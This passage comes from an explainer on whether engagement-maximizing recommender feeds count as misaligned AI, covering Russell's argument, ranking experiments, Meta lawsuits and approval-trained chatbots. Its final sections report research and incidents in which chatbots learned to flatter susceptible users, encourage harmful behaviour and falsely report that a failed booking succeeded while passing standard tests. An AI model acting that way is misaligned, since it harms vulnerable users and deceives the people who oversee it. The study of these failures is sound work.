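Kuaishou reports that the system raised satisfaction in live tests and now runs in the app. Li and colleagues compared viewers' answers to the satisfaction question with their behaviour and found that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual. This shows that people weren't answering at random, but the cases that matter most here are those where satisfaction and engagement differ. The question also appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or through half of the video, so it misses videos they skipped right away.

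### What a better objective costs

Companies rarely publish what they lose by changing an objective. The fullest collection of figures is in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of academics and people with experience at large platforms.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gives a test group a partly chronological feed (2018) | 3% less time after 10 days | Still falling when the test ended |
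| Facebook and Instagram do the same (2020) | | 20% and 10% less time on average over three months |
| Twitter keeps a test group on a chronological feed from 2016 | | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes many quality measures for a test group | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Less activity than other users after two years |

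Replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed causes a large and lasting drop in use. Keeping engagement in the formula and adding a measure of quality reduces use a little at first, but can make up for the loss later. Companies may miss this benefit because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, they typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing. A test that short would have counted against YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos. It would also have favoured removing Facebook's quality measures, a mistake that showed up in users' activity only much later.

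Using surveys has a different weakness in that a feed that ranks by predicted answers is still using a proxy, and sometimes a weak one. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys in ranking, but one said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers people gave. Ranking by what people say they want can also show them fewer posts from political opponents, as Milli and co-authors found on Twitter.

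Another option is to promote posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging. In 2020, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that drew it from one side. Twitter used a similar principle to choose which user-written corrections to display under misleading posts, and its researchers found that readers rated the chosen ones more helpful.

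The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month trial of five rankers, tested bridging on whole feeds. The ranker that chose political posts for their appeal to both parties had no significant effect on affective polarization but reduced the time people spent on X.

The trial also found that, across all five rankers, people's reports of their experiences on the platforms were 0.038 standard deviations worse, a slightly larger change than the fall in polarization. The declines were largest for adding news (0.068) and challenging political stereotypes (0.064), while demoting outrage had no significant effect. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may find negative news and posts that contradict their expectations unpleasant, and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued. Adding news reduced polarization, so it was better for society on that measure, but it made the feed worse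 for its users.

Stray and colleagues also argue that companies may be passing up improvements that wouldn't reduce engagement, because time spent on X rose while polarization fell. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team says it doesn't know why time spent rose on X but fell on Facebook and Reddit. Some members are now building ranking tools for Bluesky, where people could use such feeds without a browser extension.

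### Can users train the algorithm themselves?

Even if the company keeps its objective, users might steer the feed by ignoring whatever they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead a user would have to look for this to be worthwhile.

The model uses Kleinberg and colleagues' two-part user, in which system 2 decides whether to open an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. Items are either tempting or useful. Tempting items hold everyone longer, but some users get more value from useful ones. The algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time. It isn't told which kind of user it is serving, so it updates its estimate each time the person opens or refuses an item.

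Suppose that most users like tempting items best, so the algorithm shows them by default. Maria gets 10 points from a useful item and 8 from a tempting one. If she refuses the tempting item, she loses 8 points, but the algorithm learns what kind of user she is and shows her useful items from then on, each worth 2 points more. She needs four of these to make up her loss. In general, refusing pays only if

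number of items she looks ahead > value of a useful item / (value of a useful item − value of a tempting item)

which here is 10 / (10 − 8), or 5, including the one she refuses. If she looks less far ahead than this, she will do what suits her for now and open the tempting item, and the algorithm will go on showing her more. If the tempting item were worth 9.5 points to her, she would have to look more than 20 items ahead. Small losses are therefore the hardest to escape, even though they add up over a long session.

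A button that takes a little effort to press makes this easier. Suppose that pressing it loses Maria 1 point and that tempting items hold her twice as long as useful ones. She can press the button on every tempting item to show that she isn't interested, and open just under half of them. At that rate, tempting items no longer get more viewing time than useful ones. On average she gets 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 points from a tempting item instead of nothing. She therefore loses 5 points instead of 8, and has to look only 3.5 items ahead.

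The "not interested" buttons on X and Facebook could work like this if the company gives them enough weight. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls, but that the choices of those who do agree well with survey answers and measures of quality. Shirali's model also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Even a well-informed user in the model has to make an effort to get good recommendations, and real users are less well informed.

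### Russell's remedy in a feed

Russell would have the machine do more of this work. It would be uncertain about what people want and would sometimes check with them, like the robot that asks before booking a hotel room.

Uncertainty about what a user values can give a recommender system a reason to ask. In a hypothetical example, someone often watches political arguments late at night. The system estimates a 70% chance that they value these videos, at 1 point each, and a 30% chance that they regret them, at −2 points each. The expected value is 0.1 points per video, or 10 points for 100 more videos. If the system asks first and stops when the answer is no, the expected total rises to 0.7 × 100 = 70 points. A system that maximizes viewing time would gain nothing by asking unless regret made the person watch less.

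No platform appears to have built such a feed at scale. Meta's survey model comes closer than a formula that counts only clicks, since it uses people's answers as evidence of what they want. But Meta picks viewers to survey at random, whereas Russell's machine would ask when it was unsure and the answer mattered. The ranking formula then maximizes the predicted answer like any other score. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes a project, then under way, in which Meta staff and outside researchers were working on a Facebook feed that responds to participants' feedback over several months.

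Asking people also has limits. At Kuaishou's response rate, a system would learn almost nothing directly about any one person, and asking more often would annoy people. Their answers also don't show whether the feed has changed them. Bob, for example, would rate conspiracy theories highly once a system had converted him.

Such a machine would also have to avoid altering people to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts is one attempt at this, but they tested it only on simulated users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, lists open problems in the field, including getting feedback that doesn't come from behaviour, optimizing for long-term outcomes, and measuring the effects recommenders cause. A feed of the kind Russell proposes would need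 progress on all three, and a company willing to accept any loss of engagement.

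## Is this misaligned AI or corporate choice?

According to premise 6 of Russell's argument, the harm comes from designing AI by giving a machine a fixed objective. Many people who accept that feeds do harm would attribute it to the company instead.

They reply that the ranker is doing its job. A platform that sells advertising wants people to come back and stay, so it builds a system that gets them to, and it makes money as a result. If the company wanted a different feed, its engineers could change a weight, as X's did several times in the autumn of 2026. On this view, users' lost sleep is an externality, like the harm to people downstream when a factory saves money by emptying its waste into a river. The remedies for both are liability, taxes, regulation and competition.

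This kind of harm doesn't require AI, since casinos, cigarette makers and tabloid newspapers profited from habits that people regretted long before anyone trained a neural network. AI doesn't guarantee it either, since users can inspect and change the ranking on Bluesky's MySky feed. A company's interests are also a guide to which bad objectives it will fix. YouTube dropped click-through when clickbait was spoiling the site, whereas Zuckerberg would not extend Facebook's fix for reshares if it reduced interactions too much. If the owner is the problem, better technical alignment could make things worse, because a ranker that followed its owner's wishes more closely would earn more from the same habits.

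### LeCun and Russell in 2019

Yann LeCun made a version of this reply to Russell in a public thread on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* reproduces in full.

The discussion in the transcript starts from a *Scientific American* article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Much of it is about an imaginary robot that fetches coffee and might stop people from turning it off. LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.

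Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." His examples were social media algorithms that maximize click-through, a photo-labelling system trained only to minimize its total errors, and fossil-fuel companies that maximize profit, an example he borrowed from Danny Hillis.

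Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, then said that the value alignment problem also applies to powerful people and companies, because their interests can diverge from the common good. He mentioned corruption, and companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil.

LeCun replied that the problems Russell described "have nothing to do with AI per se". He thought they came from the difficulty of giving corporations and other organizations objectives that serve the common good, which is a matter of law, economics, policy and ethics. He said people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear, and gave his employer, Facebook, as an example. It had stopped maximizing click-through several years earlier and stopped using time spent about two years earlier. It had also limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. LeCun expected machines to be easier to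 correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can influence people only through education and laws.

Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines, and suggested fining or taxing companies that hurt the common good without breaking any law. Russell said that LeCun's example "makes my point for me", because Facebook had dropped those objectives for being wrong. He said the platform wasn't especially intelligent but was very powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day. Facebook had still given it the wrong objective. The company had managed to reset that objective, but Russell assumed that the new one was fixed too. He added that the platform operated inside a corporation designed to maximize profit, which "means we cannot switch it off".

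LeCun found the Facebook story "unremarkable". He wrote that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought the real disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building something powerful with an objective that nobody could change.

Later disclosures support parts of both arguments. Facebook did replace its objective, as LeCun said. But by the time he wrote, the company's own researchers had reported that the new objective rewarded negative posts, and the company had not yet corrected it. Being able to update an objective doesn't help much when the people who control it have a reason to wait.

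Russell's argument has a gap as well. A company's choice of a bad objective doesn't by itself discredit fixed objectives, just as setting a thermostat to the wrong temperature doesn't discredit thermostats. His case is stronger because Facebook asked its users about a better objective and still ended up with a formula that rewarded quarrels. But the "we" in "we cannot switch it off" must mean the public, because Facebook could switch its ranking off at any time and had done so for some users in tests. Russell was therefore describing a failure to control a corporation, which is close to LeCun's diagnosis.

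### Costs that the objective leaves out

Russell said economists were making essentially the same point as he was when they called harm to outsiders, such as pollution, an externality. In his view, an externality is something that a system's objective leaves out and that gets damaged when the system pursues that objective. Governments can correct for pollution fairly easily by measuring it and charging for it, but he thought this would be much harder for the manipulation of what people want and know.

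Suppose a change to a feed earns a company $1 million a year and costs its users $3 million in lost sleep and regretted hours. If a regulator can measure the whole loss and charge the company for it, the company will undo the change. If the regulator can prove only a quarter of the loss, the charge is $750,000, and the company will keep the change because it still makes $250,000 a year.

If Russell is right about externalities, we don't entirely have to choose between blaming AI and blaming the company, because the ranker and the company both pursue an objective that leaves out the user's interests. But a cigarette company can't advertise to teenagers unless its staff think of it, whereas a ranker can learn that angry posts get replies and promote them without anyone at the company having considered it. Harm is therefore more likely to arise by accident, and the company can still decide what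 to do when it finds out.

### Three companies with the same feed

A feed that keeps people up later than they want is misaligned with its users, whatever the company intended. It is also misaligned with society if tired users do worse at school or cause more accidents. What the developer intended and knew matters only for deciding whether the system is misaligned with the developer, which is what AI researchers usually mean by misalignment.

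Suppose three companies' apps use the same ranker with the same weights, and all their users spend 20 minutes a day longer on the app than they would like.

- The unaware company wants people to be glad they used its app. It assumes that longer visits mean happier users, and has never checked.
- The stuck company has checked and wants to fix the problem. But too few people answer its surveys, and every other measure it has tried has let some of the unwanted use through.
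- The contented company has also checked. It has a fix that works, and has decided that it would rather have the advertising revenue.

| Company | Misaligned with the developer? | Misaligned with users? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Yes | Yes | Asking users, then changing the objective |
| Stuck | Yes | Yes | Better ways for a system to learn what people want |
| Contented | No | Yes | Fines, liability, regulation or competition |

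The unaware company and the stuck company would both accept a feed that did exactly what they wanted, and their users would get their 20 minutes back. The contented company already has that feed. Its system is misaligned AI only if "misaligned" means misaligned with users or society, and making the system more obedient to the company would not help those users.

A company may also have a fix but not use it, for fear that its users would move to a rival with a more compelling app. This is a problem of incentives, so the company needs a rule that also binds its rivals more than it needs a better algorithm.

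Real companies also move between these categories, and their staff don't all want the same thing. When Facebook launched its "meaningful social interactions" formula, it seems to have been largely unaware of what the formula would reward. By April 2020, Zuckerberg knew of a fix and had limited what he would give up for it. The formula began as something close to misaligned AI and became, at least in part, a corporate choice.

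Laws and fines could change what the contented company wants, but they wouldn't teach the unaware company or the stuck company what its users want. That problem would remain even without a profit motive. Behaviour is a poor guide to people's wishes even for a well-meaning platform, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A public broadcaster with no advertisers might be misled in the same way. If its viewers watched cooking lessons for 20 minutes and televised arguments for 40, a ranker trained on viewing time would show them more arguments, whether or not they were glad they had watched them.

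This is the best defence of premise 6 because it identifies a fault that better incentives wouldn't remove. But it doesn't show that the fault causes most of the harm. A broadcaster that cared about its viewers would probably ask them and act on the answers, while a company that profits from regretted viewing has less reason to ask.

The three imaginary feeds look identical to their users. To tell them apart, we need the companies' internal records. Lawsuits in the United States have made some of Meta's records public.

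### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against Meta within days of each other. Both cases had to get past the First Amendment's free speech protections and Section 230, a 1996 law that generally stops US courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

| Case | Outcome | What happened on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta, Los Angeles | $6 million in damages, March 2026; Meta appealed | Jurors could not hold the companies liable for recommending other people's posts |
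| New Mexico v. Meta | $375 million in penalties, March 2026; $567 million fund, August 2026 | The judge found harm but ordered no change to the design of the algorithms |
| States v. Meta, federal court in Oakland | Settled in August 2026 for $12 billion to $17.2 billion | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed |
| Teenage plaintiff v. Meta | Settled during trial, October 2026 | No verdict |

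According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*, K.G.M. is a 20-year-old Californian who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She alleged that the companies had designed features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, likes, notifications and algorithmic recommendations to exploit young users' psychology. She blamed her compulsive use for depression, anxiety, body-image problems and self-harm. Her trial was the first to reach a verdict in a group of cases with more than 1,600 plaintiffs. Meta's lawyer accepted that she had had mental health difficulties but disputed Instagram's part in them.

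Judge Carolyn Kuhl had framed the litigation early on as a question about corporate conduct. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), she wrote that the issue was whether a company may "maximize its own benefit and advertising revenue" at the expense of young users' health. In November 2025 she let K.G.M.'s claims go to trial. She held that there was evidence that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications had harmed K.G.M. independently of anything other users posted (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*).

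That distinction shaped what the jury could decide. Although K.G.M. had complained about recommendations, the jurors were told that they could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to her and could consider only harm from the design or operation of the platforms. The jury found Meta and Google negligent, but its verdict can't be read as a finding that an engagement-maximizing ranker harmed anyone. Endless scrolling, for example, is a feature that someone at the company decided to build, and it keeps loading the page without learning or optimizing anything.

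The instruction comes from *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Critics care about it because the line between design and content is hard to draw. An endless page of posts that nobody wanted to see wouldn't keep anybody scrolling, and autoplay only holds people if the recommender has picked a video they will watch. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warned supporters of the two March verdicts to think about what they were applauding, though it also called Meta "a terrible company" that put growth ahead of users' safety.

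On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she again rejected the argument that Section 230 protected the companies (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., she found substantial evidence that Meta had shown a "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of young users, and that YouTube had put profits ahead of safety concerns. If those findings stand, both firms were much closer to a company that is content with what its system does than to one that is unaware of it.

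Meta told MediaPost that the plaintiff's legal theory was an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). By 11 July it had appealed, challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

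### What the New Mexico judge found

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first part of the trial, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by misleading people about the risks of its platforms, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part without a jury and ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in the case, writes in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026) that this was the first such finding against a social media platform.

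Unlike the Los Angeles jurors, Biedscheid could consider the recommender. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws on Arvind Narayanan, who testified that such algorithms choose items according to goals set by their developers. He said Meta could have set different goals, given more weight to safety, well-being or education, asked users more often what they valued, and measured value over the long run instead of relying on very short experiments. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

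Biedscheid also found that Meta knew of the risks. Witnesses described an internal report showing that by 2018 the company knew that autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". Another presentation, in August 2022, reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. This is strong evidence for the corporate-choice view, because it shows that Meta knew of the risks and had alternatives. It is weaker evidence that the alternatives would have worked, since Narayanan only described objectives that Meta could have tried.

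One set of findings fits Russell's account better. Besides posts, Instagram recommends accounts that people are predicted to engage with. In June 2019 Meta found in tests that people who followed children's accounts got recommendations for more of them. An internal document from that month reported that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children to abuse them. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, even when the interest is young girls.

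Probably no one at Meta wanted this. The system produced it by optimizing for engagement, so it was misaligned with the developer as well as with users and society. But Meta knew about the problem from June 2019. In October 2020, an employee wrote in an internal chat that 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules came from the feature that suggests people a user may know. The system's design can explain how the problem arose, but not why it was still there 16 months after the tests.

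The judge's conclusions about mental health rest on more disputed evidence. Zachary Ward, a health scientist, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. But Ward could adjust only for influences the survey recorded, and his estimate covers all social media, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from ranking. It also doesn't settle the wider dispute among researchers about how social media affects adolescents.

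### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

Meta had argued that the court should treat it like a factory that pollutes the air. A judge could make the factory stop polluting and clean up, but could not close it or take over its production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, with the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the harm to children as the pollution.

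He then refused to order any changes to the design of Meta's algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared them to putting a factory into receivership. He also thought that ordering Meta to change how its platforms displayed posts would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He had decided that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from the lawsuit, so he could hold the company responsible for the effects of a design that he didn't think he could order it to change.

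The judge also refused to appoint a child safety monitor. He reasoned that an ordinary monitor measures pollutants against a set limit, whereas this one would also have had to choose the pollutants and set the limits. Russell had predicted a similar difficulty in 2019, when he contrasted pollution with manipulation. A court can tax or ban what it can measure, but nobody has yet given a court a way to measure how a feed affects people's preferences.

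Biedscheid also declined to restrict endless scrolling and autoplay, although the US Surgeon General had recommended in 2026 that companies eliminate both. He thought these features were too closely tied to the presentation of posts, whereas Kuhl had allowed a jury to treat them as design. He was also reluctant to restrict one company when its competitors used the same features and weren't in court. He concluded that legislators or regulators would have to deal with this problem of the commercially stuck company. KANW (2026), a New Mexico public radio station, reported that Torrez thought some of the laws limiting the judge were outdated.

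The order still changes a good deal for teenagers in New Mexico over the next five years. Meta must stop most notifications to them overnight and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. It must also show them screens that explain how a feed can lead them down a rabbit hole and how to reset it. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to them, so the judge did restrict the recommender in one respect, though he left its objective alone. Many of the measures depend on knowing users' ages. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that this will be difficult, partly because a federal privacy law limits the data that Meta can collect from young children.

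In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission listed TikTok's highly personalized recommender system among the addictive features, along with endless scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, and suggested that TikTok adapt the recommender. The finding is not a final decision, and TikTok rejected it. The law also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

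### What the settlements change

Meta agreed to something similar three weeks after the New Mexico order. The settlement cut short a trial that had begun in August in federal court in Oakland, involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, four of the 29 states that had sued the company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement on 26 August. According to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meta guaranteed $12 billion, and teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalized. Meta thus consented to the kind of feed change that Biedscheid thought a court could not impose.

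PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the agreement also sets a two-hour daily limit, locks teenagers out overnight and gives Meta six months to make the changes. The payments run for ten years and could reach $17.2 billion. If Meta paid that sum evenly, each year's payment would be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* gives as $201 billion. Meta could absorb payments of that size, so the product changes probably matter more than the money.

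The settlement also addresses the fear of losing users to rivals. If competitors become bound by similar rules, Meta will extend the overnight lock, tighten the daily limit and pay the states more. These terms make sense if competition is part of what keeps Meta from going further alone. They also suit a company that wants its competitors to face the same restrictions, and Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures.

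The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, calls the new commitments an improvement but says that most of them repeat what a growing number of states already require. Many also overlap with protections that Meta already claims to offer. The reported terms don't change what the ranker maximizes for adults or for teenagers who keep the personalized feed.

On 30 October Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported another settlement, this time with a teenager who accused Meta of making Instagram and Facebook addictive. Settlements end cases before a jury can decide what caused the harm, so Meta's appeal in Los Angeles is an important test of whether US courts can separate the design of a feed from the posts in it. If the appeal court says they can't, plaintiffs will find it harder to sue over endless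 scrolling and autoplay, and harder still to sue over the recommender.

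## Does the case warn of worse from more capable AI?

Premise 7 of Russell's argument is that a more capable system built in the same way would do more damage. He reaches this premise by describing what a simple click-maximizing algorithm has done and asking readers to imagine a really intelligent one. "More damage" could mean more of what people already blame feeds for, such as lost evenings and angrier politics, or it could mean damage that nobody could stop because the machine could prevent people from correcting it. Russell's book is mainly about keeping control of machines, so the feed example also has to be a small version of the second danger.

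### A feed and the feared machine

The table compares feeds with the machine Russell fears and shows which features each kind of damage would require.

| Feature | In feeds? | Needed for more damage of the same kind? | Needed for damage that nobody can stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy pursued at huge scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People are part of what the system optimizes | Yes | Yes, for manipulation | No |
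| People notice the harm late | Yes | No, but it adds to the damage | No, but it makes it likelier |
| Owners are reluctant to stop | Yes | No, but it adds to the damage | No, but it makes it likelier |
| Planning in new situations | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Concealment | No | No | Yes, if people are watching |
| Resistance to correction | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | This is the damage itself |

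A feed may be able to raise its score by changing its users, but nobody has shown that a deployed ranking system learned to do so. There is better evidence that companies can be slow to discover what their systems reward and reluctant to fix it. Facebook took most of a year to work out what its 2018 formula rewarded, and Zuckerberg then limited what he would give up to fix it.

Extra capability doesn't have to make a feed worse. Meta's survey model predicted people's interests better than the rules it replaced, and both satisfaction and engagement rose. Harm comes when a system gets better at raising a score that no longer tracks what people want. If companies keep such a score, the features feeds already have are enough reason to expect more damage of the same kind from more capable systems.

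Damage that people couldn't stop would require more than that. YouTube's SlateQ ranker looks ahead to a limited extent, but it can only choose videos, and it bases its estimates on what followed similar choices. It couldn't work out a response to something outside its training, such as a decision to shut it down. It has no information about its engineers, so it couldn't try to hide anything from them. When X's staff changed a weight in the autumn of 2026, the ranking changed and the software did nothing to prevent it. Resistance to changing feeds has come from executives, advertisers and users' habits.

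None of this is evidence that more capable systems will be easy to control. Nobody would expect a program that only ranks posts to resist being shut down. Evidence about more capable systems has to come from Russell's argument that a machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to stay switched on, or from tests of more capable models, such as the deceptive one that OpenAI scrapped in 2026.

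### Shah's objections

Around 2021, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the most widely read arguments for worrying about recommender systems, including Vendrov and Nixon's proposal and an interview with Tristan Harris, and found them unconvincing.

He complained that too much of the evidence was armchair theory. Companies have an incentive to train systems that hold people's attention, and he accepted this as a reason to raise the hypothesis that feeds do serious harm, but not as enough to make it likely. For a technology that billions of very different people use, he considered armchair theory only slightly better than random guessing, and thought that even medium-quality data should override it. The data he had seen didn't favour the hypothesis. But he said that nobody knew whether there was a major problem, and other people's confidence annoyed him.

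Some of the data he asked for now exists. The experiment on phone use found a good deal of unwanted scrolling, and the trial on X found that switching on the ranked feed shifted people's views on policy. Both results support milder claims than the ones he criticized. His objection still stands against the claim that deployed systems have learned to change what people want.

Shah also denied that work on feeds would teach researchers much about AI alignment. He saw the core of the alignment problem as a system acting deliberately and planning in situations nobody has seen before, which recommender systems don't do. He therefore thought that anyone worried about advanced AI should work on that problem directly.

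The best reply is that harmful strategies don't require intent, so a system isn't safe just because it doesn't plan. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop produced far-sighted behaviour in agents that didn't plan, and a company's A/B tests might produce habit-forming feeds in the same way.

The warning from recommender systems doesn't extend to loss of control. Selection favours strategies that have already worked often enough to make a measurable difference. A company might test thousands of rankers that differ in how many serial dramas they show, but it will never test rankers that differ in how well they avoid being shut down, because none of them can avoid it. Without intent, a system shaped by selection also has no strategy for a situation that hasn't come up.

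Natural selection produced animals that plan, though it does no planning itself. Training might similarly turn a sufficiently capable system into a planner, even if nobody wanted one. This is a serious argument about advanced AI, but it depends on what the system could become, so a ranker that can only order posts is little evidence for or against it.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots offer a better test of whether the same incentive does more damage in a more capable system, because they write their own replies instead of choosing among other people's posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. Micah Carroll had earlier worked on simulated recommenders, and the researchers see the same incentive in both systems. Their work is at least one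 case of the spillover that Vendrov and Nixon hoped for and Shah doubted.

The researchers started with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already had safety training. They had it talk to users played by other language models, trained it on the conversations that users rated especially well or badly, and repeated the process. When users talked about temptations such as drugs, the chatbot learned to encourage those who rewarded encouragement. When it tried to book a ticket with a faulty tool whose errors the user couldn't see, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to play down the risks when users asked about trying something harmful, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

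The researchers first assumed that every user rewarded bad behaviour. They then made only 2% of users susceptible in the conversations about temptation. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from cues in the conversation. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else suitable advice.

An invented example shows how capability makes this possible. Suppose an honest answer gets approval from 60% of all users, and a flattering answer gets approval from 90% of the susceptible 2% and 20% of everyone else.

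| Chatbot | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 60% |
| Always flattering | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4% |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6% |

With the same objective and the same users, a chatbot does best by being honest if it can't tell users apart, and by flattering the susceptible ones if it can. On a service with a million users, 20,000 people would get the harmful flattery, and the company would see approval rise by 0.6 percentage points.

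Mixing standard safety data into the chatbots' training, in one case up to three quarters of the material, did little to fix them. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better but sometimes backfired. After this filtering, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change.

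The booking chatbot's behavior comes closer to concealment than anything a feed does, since it deceived its users. But it passed the tests because they didn't cover the users it had learned to target, and there is no sign that it was trying to get past the tests. When Williams and colleagues let some models write out their reasoning before answering, the models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, though this text may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

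As with the simulated recommenders, the researchers built an environment that rewarded manipulation, and it had no real users. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the results come from chatbots seeking approval within a turn or two. This short-term approval-seeking is more like clickbait than the slow reshaping of preferences that Russell describes.

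### What has happened since

A few months later, something similar happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in an A/B test liked it.

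The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a *New York Times* investigation. It adds that users had returned more often to this version and that the team responsible for tone had warned against it. By then, the share of users who came back each day or week had become a key measure of success. The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. This count can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

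The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its published rules for the model discourage flattery, so the update was misaligned with the developer as well as with users. The quick reversal also supports LeCun's claim that objectives are easy to correct, at least when the fault is obvious enough for users to mock it.

Subtler faults may be harder to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's view of reality or their values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some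 people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings might reflect a real wish to defer to the AI. As with recommender systems, it is hard to work out what people want from what they click.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it friendlier and more personal for some people and more distant for others. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, users of the friendly versions became sadder about conversations ending, by about 6 points compared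 with users of the distant ones. The four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

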